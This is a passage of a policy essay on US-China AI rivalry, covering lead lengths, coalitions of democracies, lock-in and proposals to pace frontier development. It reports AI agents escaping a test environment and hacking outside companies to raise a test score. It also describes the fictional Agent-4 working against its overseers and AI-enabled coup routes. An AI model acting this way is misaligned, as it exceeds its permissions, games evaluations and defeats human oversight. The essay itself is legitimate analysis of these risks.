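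The United States gained some advantages from its monopoly on the atomic bomb. Japan surrendered within days of the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, though historians still dispute how much the Soviet declaration of war contributed. The bomb also reassured Western European governments that faced a much larger Soviet army. When Stalin blockaded West Berlin in 1948, President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain, and Soviet forces did not shoot down the planes supplying the city. But those bombers weren't equipped to carry atomic bombs, and Stalin had other reasons to avoid a war.

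The American nuclear monopoly did not stop Stalin from imposing communist governments on Eastern Europe or blockading Berlin, and it did not stop Mao Zedong's forces from winning most of China. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control nuclear technology and America would eventually give up its bombs. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and built its own bombs.

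One reason was that the American arsenal was small, with about nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 a year later and 50 in mid-1948. If the United States had attacked, the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in response. American leaders were also unwilling to kill huge numbers of people to prevent a future threat. Bostrom considers what a more ruthless government might have done, such as building a large arsenal and threatening to destroy any other country's nuclear industry. The size of the arsenal suggests that the United States lacked a decisive strategic advantage, at least until 1948. American restraint alone doesn't prove this, because Bostrom's definition concerns what a country is able to do.

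The United States also misjudged how long its monopoly would last. The CIA thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953. But spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, had given Moscow the American plutonium design, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied it. Even with the design, the Soviet Union needed years to build reactors and plutonium plants, whereas someone who stole a model's weights could run them immediately on chips they already had.

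In another respect, an AI leader would start from a weaker position than Truman did. The Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons in 1945, whereas China can already destroy American cities. But atomic bombs were useful for little except mass destruction, so few people would believe a threat to use them over a minor dispute. A government could use AI every day to break into networks or raise output, without threatening to kill anyone. Atomic bombs also could not design better bombs, so if AI can improve itself for long enough, a lead of 49 months could be worth far more than it was to Truman.

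## Leading in order to set the rules and values

A country that can't dominate its rivals may still strongly influence how everyone uses AI. Many advocates of an American lead care less about conquest than about whose rules and values the most capable systems will follow. They are defending premise 4, that the leader would use its power better than its rival.

The argument for leading in order to set the rules and values has four parts. Developers build their own society's norms into their models. The country with the best models writes the standards that others adopt. Other countries side with it to get access to those models, which strengthens it further. And AI could do the work of the police, soldiers and censors on whom every dictator now depends, so an authoritarian government that had it might never fall. An outcome that is very hard to reverse is usually called lock-in.

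### Anthropic's two scenarios

The fullest recent version of this argument is Anthropic's May 2026 paper *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*. In its good scenario, Washington has closed the gaps in its chip controls and stopped Chinese companies from distilling American models. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028, and the lead is growing. China can't match that year's advances until 2029 or 2030, and its AI firms sell only to a few autocracies. The lead attracts allies, who enlarge both the market for American AI and the group of countries setting norms. Washington also has more leverage in AI safety talks with Beijing.

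In the bad scenario, Washington has done nothing. Chinese models are a few months behind, but China puts them to use faster in its economy and armed forces, and Huawei and Alibaba data centres run cheap, adequate models across poorer countries. The gap today is also about a few months, so the scenario is bad because of China's faster adoption. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding disputes that China would adopt AI faster, noting that Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate.

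Anthropic sees four fronts in the competition: the capability of models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad, and resilience, meaning political stability while AI disrupts the economy. It considers capability the most important. It objects to the word "race" because there is no finish line after which one side has won for good, but it also warns that the chance to secure a lead may soon pass. These positions are hard to reconcile unless leads reinforce themselves, because otherwise a country that is behind in 2028 could recover later. Anthropic thinks leads do reinforce themselves, because advantages in compute and in AI-assisted research compound.

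Ding compares the paper to religious dogma and lists seven assumptions he considers unfounded. One is that transformative AI will arrive in 2028. Amodei had earlier expected it in 2026 or 2027, and Ding takes the later date as a sign that it will always be two years away. This objection is weaker now that several forecasters have brought their dates forward. A reader who admired Ding's book complained in a comment on his post that he hardly considered self-improving AI. Ding's doubts about how fast armies and industries can absorb a new model have held up better.

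Anthropic would profit from the policies it recommends. Chip controls hold back its Chinese competitors, a crackdown on distillation protects its models from copying, and government support for AI exports brings it customers. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also asked for rules that would cost it money. In June 2026 he proposed giving the US government power to block the release of unsafe models, including Anthropic's.

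### How the coalition of democracies developed

The idea predates Anthropic's paper by two years. In July 2024, *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposed that the United States and its democratic allies lead in AI and share the benefits. O'Keefe modeled the proposal on Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to help other countries use nuclear technology peacefully.

Amodei used the same comparison that October in *Machines of Loving Grace*. The physicist Max Tegmark quotes the key passage in *The Hopium Wars*, which attacks Amodei's plan. Under the plan, a coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, scale up quickly and deny chips to its adversaries. It would gain military superiority (the stick) and offer AI's benefits to countries that supported its strategy of promoting democracy (the carrot). Eventually, even its worst adversaries would be better off accepting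 the offer than competing. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* says the plan also included using AI to defeat autocracies' censorship. Beijing would then have reason to see the carrot, as well as the stick, as a threat to its rule.

Others soon made similar proposals. In December 2024, *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) urged the United States to work with allies to secure a "democratic advantage" in frontier AI. A month later, Amodei (2025) wrote in the Wall Street Journal that the incoming Trump administration could establish a historic advantage for "the free world".

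In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei set out a version that is more like a treaty organisation. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment, coordinate safety testing, defend one another and reject AI-powered repression. Each would keep full authority over its own affairs. Less naturally aligned countries could join if they met the standards, and Amodei hopes the whole world eventually will.

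### Whether models carry their makers' values

A state's values do not necessarily carry over to the models built there. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave two moral surveys to ten Chinese and ten American models and compared the answers with those of thousands of people in both countries. One survey covers principles such as loyalty and equality, and the other asks whether acts such as divorce and euthanasia are ever justifiable. All the models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. Asking in Chinese, or telling a model that it was Chinese, made little difference. On the second survey, the Chinese models leaned slightly less towards American answers than the American models did, but this difference was only a tenth as large as the overall American tilt.

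The researchers left out the second survey's questions about security and political regimes because they had no Chinese answers to compare. Those are the subjects on which Beijing is most likely to interfere with a model, and on them a model's origin does matter. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave models identical political requests and changed only the country concerned. Chinese models refused far more often when the country was China than when it was foreign or fictional. They refused requests about organising more often than requests about opinions, and they often refused to help even with peaceful rallies in support of the government. China's censors have long followed the same pattern, tolerating some complaints but suppressing whatever might lead to collective action.

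Chinese models therefore seem to have a largely American moral outlook with a narrow set of Chinese political restrictions added. Many of these restrictions are probably deliberate. *We're Cooked!* (2026) cites a finding by Bladon and Bent that geopolitical bias comes significantly from post-training, the stage at which a company shapes the behaviour of a model that has already learned from text. Other people can remove the restrictions when the weights are public. Ding notes that the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 model to remove its censorship. Most users won't do this, and Liu and colleagues warn that restrictions in the weights remain wherever the model is used. A ministry in Nairobi that downloads a Chinese model might get censorship it didn't ask for, but it would not get the Communist Party's entire worldview.

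### Whether the country ahead sets the norms

Bill Drexel made a broader moral case for leadership in CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025). He identified four areas in which American and Chinese choices will set precedents for everyone: the conduct of war, state power over citizens, human genetics, and catastrophic risks. He saw little prospect of agreement in any of them, and almost none on state power. He argued that if China is uncooperative, near-equal capabilities would lead to "a race to the bottom" in norms, so the United States should extend its lead as far as it can.

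The four areas don't support Drexel's argument equally. He cites China's record of "grotesque genetic research", but a Chinese court sent He Jiankui to prison after he announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018. On state power, Drexel reported that China was ahead in developing and exporting AI tools for governing, while democracies had no clear vision of their own. The United States had better models throughout, so its technical lead had not been enough to set the norms.

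Drexel (2026) took up this problem a year later in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, which describes three ways rivalry might decide AI's values. One country might get so far ahead that its values spread by themselves, which he thinks is unlikely while China is only months behind. Each country might build its values into products and sell them abroad. Or the rivals might gradually negotiate controls, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for nuclear weapons. He now thinks Washington's fixation on the first has distracted it from the other two.

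His best evidence is the internet. American engineers designed it on libertarian principles, with no central control, but China still turned it into a tool for surveillance and censorship, with help from American companies. He fears a world full of cheap authoritarian AI, alongside slightly better American products that do little for democracy or even erode it. Avoiding that would take a deliberate effort to design and sell democratic AI, which is different from building the most capable model.

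### Whether AI could make a dictatorship permanent

The argument about enforcers depends on a model's obedience, not on its own values. If a ruler needs 20 commanders to fire on a crowd, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of refusing, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one will refuse. Identical AI systems would probably all obey or all refuse, so the crowd's safety would depend on how a few people had trained one system.

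Lock-in can matter even if it is not absolute. A regime with a 2 per cent chance of falling each year has about a 13 per cent chance of lasting a century. If AI cut the yearly risk to 0.1 per cent, that chance would rise to about 90 per cent. The regime could use AI to find dissidents before they organised, but AI might protect it less against feuds within the ruling party or the death of a leader.

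It's less clear that an American lead would stop a government from using AI to repress its own people, since it can do that with a good model even if another country has a better one. Suppose China wanted AI to read 10,000 tokens (fragments of words) a day for each of its 1.4 billion people. With a small model that costs 10 cents per million tokens, this would cost about $500 million a year, which China could easily afford. If China needed a more capable model, an American lead of 12 to 24 months would delay the repression by about that long, unless chips stayed too scarce to run the model or the United States used the time to change the regime.

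Amodei accepts part of this in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He warns that even if several powers balanced one another, each could permanently repress its own population, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. He therefore argues for denying China chips and building an international taboo against AI-enabled totalitarianism. The taboo could protect people in China only if their government came to care about it.

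### How bad a Chinese lead would be, and for whom

Chinese citizens would probably suffer most from AI-enabled repression, as Amodei says, but they are exposed to much of it whichever country leads in AI. A Chinese lead would make more difference to people in other countries.

The most concrete danger for Americans is hacking. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had been first to build a model as good at finding software flaws as Claude Mythos Preview, the Communist Party could have used it to penetrate American infrastructure before anyone else had a comparable model. Ding concedes that this argument has some merit, because Chinese rules might require a company to report software flaws to the state first. But he finds those rules ambiguous and doubts that AI helps attackers more than defenders.

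People living under other autocrats could also lose, since China exports surveillance technology that makes repression cheaper. Ding thinks it's a big leap to conclude that these exports would entrench repression around the world. He quotes the internet scholars Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who argue that Chinese internet infrastructure is unlikely to increase repression by governments that haven't already embraced authoritarianism, just as the American internet failed to liberate China. Their argument should reassure people in democracies such as Canada, but it doesn't apply to dissidents whose government already wants such tools and can't yet afford them.

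Current Affairs objects that Amodei divides the world into good democracies and bad autocracies, and calls this "shockingly simplistic". A government's treatment of its own people is an imperfect guide to how it treats foreigners, since democracies have invaded other countries and some dictatorships have left their neighbours alone. Taiwan has specific reasons to fear a Chinese lead, because Beijing claims its territory, but a Brazilian might reasonably worry about either an American or a Chinese lead.

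### Whether an American lead would stay under democratic control

Premise 4 also requires American democracy to survive while the country leads in AI. Past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, and Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to the leader. A company executive could have AI secretly build loyalty to the executive into each new generation of models, until one of them was running military equipment. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to design weapons, plan strategy and hack military systems.

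Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect a much higher risk of someone seizing power if a single project is far ahead of all others, because nobody else could detect or resist its plans. They also warn that if AI made one country globally dominant, whoever seized that country could end up controlling the world. A wider American lead therefore makes the outcome depend more on the honesty of the people in charge of it. Several American firms could stay close and check one another, so a national lead doesn't require one dominant company. But a government that fears foreign spies will be tempted to put its best work into one secret project, which Forethought advises against unless other risks make it necessary.

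Among those who might misuse AI to seize power, Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party first, democracies with strong AI second, other states with large data centres third and AI companies fourth. He admits that including AI companies is awkward because he runs one, and that safeguards are already eroding in some democracies. In June he proposed making autonomous weapons subject to oversight by courts and legislatures, banning their use inside the United States, and giving people access to AI as capable as the government's own when the government takes action against them.

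Few such protections exist yet, and the Pentagon's punishment of Anthropic and President Trump's dislike of guardrails give no reason to expect more soon. Those who accept premise 4 are therefore relying on institutions that AI itself could weaken. This doesn't make a Chinese lead preferable, since China has no independent courts or free elections to stop an abuse of power.

### Whether a coalition's rules would reach outsiders

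If forty democracies required every powerful model to pass a test of whether it would help with biological weapons, a company outside the coalition could still release the weights of an untested model, and anyone inside could download them. Because the best Chinese open-weight models follow the American frontier closely, the rule might protect members for only a few months. In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, a reply to Amodei for the Toda Peace Institute, Ryan (2026) raises the general problem that an engineered disease or an uncontrolled AI would threaten members and non-members alike.

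Ryan thinks any system for managing such risks must be able to inspect laboratories and get countries to accept its rules. A closed coalition couldn't inspect laboratories in the countries it excludes, and those countries would have little reason to accept rules they had no part in writing. He notes that developing countries appear in Amodei's essay only as recipients of benefits, although many have weak health systems and poor cyber defences. Ryan would start a United Nations process on verification and give the power to restrict the most dangerous systems to a body with a wider membership than any one coalition. He cites as a precedent the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which its drafters designed for rivals as well as friends.

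The precedent is less encouraging than it sounds. The treaty opened for signature in 1968, after five countries had already tested nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons. Ryan also recalls that talks on verifying the ban on biological weapons collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected a draft that had taken years to negotiate. He concludes that governments should start designing inspections early. An advocate of the coalition could reply that forty willing countries can act this year, while a universal agreement might take a decade.

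A coalition can influence outsiders without their consent if it controls something they need, and at present it controls the most advanced chips. That makes its rules partly enforceable, but Ding argues that tighter chip controls will undermine cooperation with China on safety, especially if inspectors one day want to use the chips themselves to verify an agreement. Anthropic expects the opposite, that Beijing will be more willing to deal with a United States that is far ahead. The two plans also overlap more than their proponents suggest. Although Amodei is sceptical of most international cooperation on AI, he sees some chance of a global agreement on biological weapons, because dictatorships don't want bioterrorism either.

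### One good leader or two flawed powers

In one scenario, a single country with good aims leads in AI so completely that no outsider can check it. In another, two powers with serious faults limit each other's power.

Suppose the good leader has a 20 per cent chance of turning tyrannical within 50 years, through a coup or a bad successor, and each of two flawed rival powers has a 40 per cent chance. With the single leader, there is a 20 per cent chance that everyone ends up under tyranny. With the two rivals, both must turn tyrannical for that to happen, and if their failures are independent the chance is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent. The balance of power is slightly safer against universal tyranny, but on average it leaves twice as many people under tyranny, assuming the two powers have equal populations. Its small advantage also disappears if one power's fall into tyranny makes the other's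 more likely, or if the rivals might destroy each other. A yearly risk of catastrophic war of 0.5 per cent adds up to 22 per cent over 50 years.

Amodei favours the first world, but he would replace the lone leader with a coalition of democracies and wants strict limits on what its members can do at home. He wants the coalition to be strong enough to contain autocracies, partly because he doubts that a balance between self-improving AI systems would last. In his 2025 report, Drexel likewise preferred American superiority to a near-equal contest, which he considered hazardous in itself.

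Forethought gives reasons to distrust the first of the two worlds even if its leader is sincere, because good aims don't protect a government from a coup. It relies on powerful actors that can check one another, though these could be companies, courts and agencies inside one country. Ryan would add an outside check through institutions that include the excluded states. Ding rejects the choice between the two worlds, as he rejects Anthropic's two scenarios, because he thinks American and Chinese AI are already too entangled for either country to control a complete system of its own.

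Tegmark thinks the comparison leaves out the most likely result, which is that companies build AGI before anyone knows how to control it. He calls the contest a "suicide race" that both countries lose if either one finishes. If he is right, neither the leader's good aims nor a balance of power between rivals would protect anyone, because people would no longer be in charge.

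## Using a lead to arrive sooner or to be more careful

Tegmark fears that the first company to build superintelligence could lose control of it. If he is right, how a leader uses its lead matters as much as how long the lead is. People who want to use the lead to arrive sooner and people who want to use it as a safety margin both support more data centres and tighter chip controls today. But they would give opposite instructions to a company that had just trained a powerful model it didn't fully understand.

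### What arriving sooner would bring

The simplest argument for speed is that delaying AI's benefits would lead to avoidable deaths. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If AI eventually prevented a tenth of those deaths, reaching that point a month sooner would save half a million lives. A government could gain months by approving power stations faster, lending money for data centres and directing scarce chips to research.

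By the same arithmetic, even a small reduction in the risk of human extinction can justify a delay. On these assumptions, waiting a year would lead to six million more deaths. With about eight billion people alive, cutting the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would save eight million lives on average. Amodei opens with the cures but spends the rest of the essay asking companies to slow down.

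These numbers also overstate the value of one country moving faster. If a Chinese company would make the same discovery eight months later, an American company that makes it first brings it forward by only eight months. The benefits may then spread whichever company was first, though not always quickly. Effective combinations of HIV drugs came into use in rich countries in 1996, but few Africans could get them until prices fell in the following decade. High prices and weak health systems caused that delay, and neither the United States nor China would remove such obstacles by winning a race in AI.

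### Whether the period before AGI is the most dangerous

Another argument for speed concerns war. In *Racing Toward Clarity*, a chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the danger is greatest before AGI arrives, when governments know something powerful is coming but can't tell how far their rivals have got. She starts from Robert Jervis's account of the security dilemma, in which one state takes a step to protect itself and another, unable to tell whether the step is defensive, assumes the worst and arms in response. AI makes this harder to avoid because progress lies in private code and data, which rivals can't count as they can missiles. Kreps concludes that moving quickly and openly would be safer than a long period of uncertainty.

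She also expects AGI itself to calm crises. Governments could use it to simulate how a rival would interpret a blockade, for example, or where sanctions might lead. If both sides' systems made similar forecasts, the leaders would be less likely to misread each other.

Whether a shorter period is safer depends on how much rushing raises the yearly risk. A 2 per cent yearly risk of catastrophe adds up to 33 per cent over 20 years but only 10 per cent over five. If rushing raises the yearly risk to 8 per cent, the total over five years is 34 per cent, about the same as over 20 years at the lower rate.

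Kreps assumes enough openness for governments to follow one another's progress. She admits that a state that opens up while its rival stays secretive could lose out, and a race would make states fear this more. Her historical example also counts against her argument, because the uncertainty continued after the new weapon arrived. She attributes the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962 to uncertainty, but they all happened after the first atomic bomb. Finally, she assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. If it arrives in 2027 or 2028, the period she worries about is almost over, and racing could shorten it by only a few months.

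### One national project or several companies

A government that wants advanced AI sooner might replace competing companies with a single project, such as the programme modelled on the Manhattan Project that Congress's advisers recommended in 2024. The project could pool the companies' chips, avoid training several nearly identical models, and guard one set of secrets.

Figures in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) give a rough idea of the gain from pooling chips. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, but a leading American company has only about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Research doesn't speed up in proportion to compute, so Parrack estimates that this 3.5-fold advantage makes research about 1.9 times as fast, which is close to the square root of 3.5. By the same rule, if each country pooled all its chips in one project,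 the American project would work about three times as fast as the Chinese one.

But a single project would lose the benefits of competition. When several companies try different methods, one company choosing a poor method does the country little harm, but a national project that did so could delay everyone. Pooling resources would probably speed up work that mainly needs chips, though it might slow down work that needs new ideas. It would also concentrate power in a few people, which is Forethought's main reason for opposing a single project.

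### A lead as a margin for safety

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that safety could depend on whether the United States leads by two years or only two months. With two months, it would almost certainly race through the intelligence explosion without stopping to check its systems. With two years, it could delay for six months at a critical point, or move much of its compute from making AI more capable to aligning it. Once China could see that it was going to lose, Washington would offer it a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference in return for accepting limits on dangerous technology.

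Bauschard (2026) asks in *The Race to What?* why the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy supplies and alliances. Aschenbrenner can answer that the lead is meant to give time to solve this problem. But that answer works only if six months of alignment research is enough, and he doesn't claim to know that it is.

The other half of the argument, that close competition makes developers careless, has better evidence. In *Unbridled AI Competition Invites Disaster*, a chapter in the same collection as Kreps's, the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies allowing them to relax their safeguards if competitors did. He adds that companies used to hold some finished models back for many months for testing, but by 2025 outside testers typically had between a few days and a few weeks.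 Brundage accepts that companies had become better at testing, but thinks competition explains part of the change. He wants strict safety and security standards, verified in every country, rather than an end to competition.

Brundage's evidence is about companies, and most of the leading ones are American, so a national lead over China does not relieve the pressure they put on one another. Suppose the best American company is one month ahead of its nearest American competitor and eight months ahead of any Chinese company. If it stops alone for safety work, it loses first place after a month, whereas all the American companies could stop together for eight months before a Chinese company caught up. The safety argument therefore depends on a lead over China and on either a single project or an agreement among American companies.

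### When the lead is shorter than expected

Suppose a country has a 12-month lead and stops improving its models for nine months to work on safety, while its rival carries on as before. The country is still three months ahead when it resumes, but if its lead was only six months, it is three months behind.

The leading country could slow down instead of stopping. If it works at a fraction s of its rival's pace for T months, its lead shrinks by (1 − s) × T months.

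| True lead | After stopping for nine months | After nine months at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 months behind | 1.5 months ahead |
| 12 months | 3 months ahead | 7.5 months ahead |
| 18 months | 9 months ahead | 13.5 months ahead |

Half speed provides less extra time than stopping, though it looks much safer. It delays the leader's next models by only 4.5 months and uses up 4.5 months of lead, so each month of delay uses up as much lead as it would in a full stop. If the leader sees its rival closing the gap faster than expected, it can speed up sooner from half speed than from a stop, because it doesn't have to restart its training runs first.

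If a rival trains its models on the leader's answers, it will also slow down when the leader stops releasing better models, so a month of safety work will shorten the lead by less than a month. But if a country spends nine months of a 12-month lead on safety work, the theft of one file could eliminate the remaining three. That is a reason to spend some of the early months on security.

### Whether a leader would slow down

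Aschenbrenner thinks even a few months could be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion, and he rejects a safety treaty with China because both sides would be too tempted to break it. A government that believed this would be reluctant to give up six months of its lead to be more careful.

The scenario *AI 2027* illustrates the choice with two endings. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, relies on an AI called Agent-4 for most of its research, and its staff find evidence that Agent-4 is working against them. China has stolen an earlier model and is about two months behind. A small committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

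In the "race" ending, the committee continues using Agent-4 because its members are afraid of China. Agent-4 builds a successor that serves its own goals, the government comes to trust it, and AI wipes out humanity in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, brings in outside researchers and builds safer models whose reasoning people can read. To stay ahead of China, the president makes other American companies sell most of their compute to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's total rises from 20 to 50 per cent. A very small number of people remain in charge.

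The lead is equally long in both endings, so in this story it makes caution possible but doesn't guarantee it. Even in the better ending, the company needs its competitors' chips to make up for the delay. The scenario is fiction, and its forecasters did not present the slowdown ending as a recommendation. A comment on the LessWrong post *On the Adolescence of Technology* points out a practical problem with evidence in the scenario. The earlier Agent-2 was mostly aligned, so nobody could have found proof of misalignment until a more dangerous model existed.

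OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down briefly in 2026, mostly after an accident or a government demand. OpenAI paused training after its agents escaped a test environment in July and hacked into outside companies, including Hugging Face, to improve their score on a security test. It paused again in September and cancelled a release. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls (Fortune, 2026). It later delayed training its next model by six weeks, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). The delays with a reported length all lasted weeks, whereas Aschenbrenner's example is six months.

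Anthropic also has a reason to keep up its speed, because it hopes to start a "race to the top" in which competitors copy its safety practices. Amodei admits that this works best for the company in front, and that being in front speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is then also encouraging others to race to superintelligence. He thinks its best practices are still far from good enough, and that spreading them doesn't justify encouraging that race.

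### The proposals to pace the frontier

Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capability, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The letter says that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and it asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. The signatories wanted the option of slowing down but, as *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) stresses, did not ask anyone to do so yet.

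By September, Amodei wanted to use the lead, because AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer and OpenAI's agents had shown what a misaligned group of them might do. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet. In 2023 he had seen little point in a pause, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers from models that weak. Now, he argued, an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps.

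1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

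On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed turning much of this into law. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, including those used only internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine frontier models, and the government could block a training run as well as a release. Evaluators inside companies would become compulsory. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one. An agency would hold back models that passed certain capability levels without adequate safeguards. *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026) notes that Amodei had also considered capping the compute companies use for research, but now prefers capability thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer.

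The waiting period would set a minimum for what Ord calls generation time. AI could help build at most six generations of models in a year with a 60-day wait, or four with a 90-day wait. Six generations that each doubled capability would still multiply it 64-fold. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, which allows up to 26 generations a year.

Amodei rejects a full stop because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because Chinese projects would pull ahead if they slowed any further. But this limit is hard to reconcile with his hope for an extra year or two. If American companies lead by three to eight months, they can't give up 12 months and stay in front. Amodei would need either a much longer lead,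 which he hopes to get from tighter chip controls, or China's agreement to slow down too.

Parrack suggests relying on the lead in compute instead. A US company with 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart could match the Chinese company's research speed with less than a third of its own chips, as long as their models were equally good. It could use the rest for safety, security and customers. Even if China caught up in model quality, the United States could run about nine times as many copies of its models as China could. Careful development might also cause less delay than it seems to, since OpenAI has already lost weeks to months to failed training runs, pauses and a cancelled release.

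Extra copies would help less with hacking than with routine work, because nine copies of a model may all miss a flaw that one better model would find. The argument also depends on keeping the chips out of China. Still, it is the best answer so far to the claim that the United States must avoid any delay.

### Reactions to pacing

Within hours of Amodei's September essay, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind joined Musk and Altman in supporting him, saying that the details needed work but the direction was correct. Altman also promised that OpenAI would admit independent evaluators (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). On the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed that companies share limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people, and raise those limits only as they prove their safeguards. Parekh points out that the proposal has no role for government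 and no means of enforcement.

David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies shape the rules to suit themselves. He argues that audits and evaluators are fixed costs that giants can afford and small firms can't. A $20 million audit would be 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company that brings in $20 billion, and 40 per cent for one that brings in $50 million. How strong the objection is depends on whom the law covers. Few small firms would have to pay if it applied only to new frontier models, but Sacks would be right about the burden if it also applied to every business that adapts an existing model.

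Sacks also dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. A company that did so alone would achieve little. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) reproduces an earlier statement by Anthropic that a lone pause "would change who the front-runner is". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes a situation in which each company does better by racing, even though all would be safer if they slowed down together. They could try to agree on a common pace, but competitors that jointly limit what they make may break competition law. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Anton Leicht says the government would have to remove that obstacle and then bind any company that refused to join, since one defector would leave almost as much risk. He saw no sign that Trump wanted to do this.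 Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, the companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House, but Congress had passed no new law.

Some critics think Amodei's plan is too gentle on the industry. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that all its proposals benefit Anthropic, and that the company was not worried enough to delay going public. He doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent. If Anthropic's investors paid them well, they would have a stake in its success, and if they earned a fifth of what its engineers did, they would soon apply for jobs there. Bank supervisors can stand up to banks because they have legal authority. Karpf was writing in September, and the November proposals partly meet his objection by making evaluators compulsory and giving the government power over Anthropic's own training runs.

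Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that a country can win either by reaching superintelligence first or by supplying the open-weight models that everyone else builds on, and that Amodei's pacing plan would hurt America's chances of both. The open-weight argument doesn't depend on how fast American companies develop AI. Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, so a law that required companies to be able to withdraw dangerous models would rule out the most capable open ones. China already leads in open-weight models, and such a law would make it harder for American companies to catch up.

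On the race to superintelligence, the charge is right about a long slowdown by one side but mostly wrong about a short one. Even the shortest estimate of the American lead is long enough for a six-week delay, while a two-year delay exceeds the longest estimate. A delay between those lengths would keep the United States ahead only if its lead is long enough, which nobody can measure precisely, or if China slows down too. China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's warnings as "fearmongering", but Scott Singer thinks Beijing may change its mind if Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models.

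## Whether self-interested states must race

If the United States and China slowed down together, neither would have to give up its position. Many advocates of racing accept that a joint slowdown would make both countries safer, but think each would do better by racing, whatever the other did. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can test that claim.

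### Two games, and what decides between them

The advocates are describing a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject that description in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) but illustrate it with the payoffs below. The American payoff comes first in each pair.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| United States races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

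If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore better for the United States whatever China does, and the same is true for China. So both race and get 2, although each would have gotten 3 if both had held back.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence would be a trust dilemma, which game theorists also call a stag hunt. The table below uses their numbers.

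| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| United States races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A country that expects its rival to hold back now gets 10 by also holding back and only 2 by racing. If it expects its rival to race, it should still race, because it gets 1 by racing and nothing by holding back. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and the countries reach mutual restraint, the better outcome, only if they trust each other enough.

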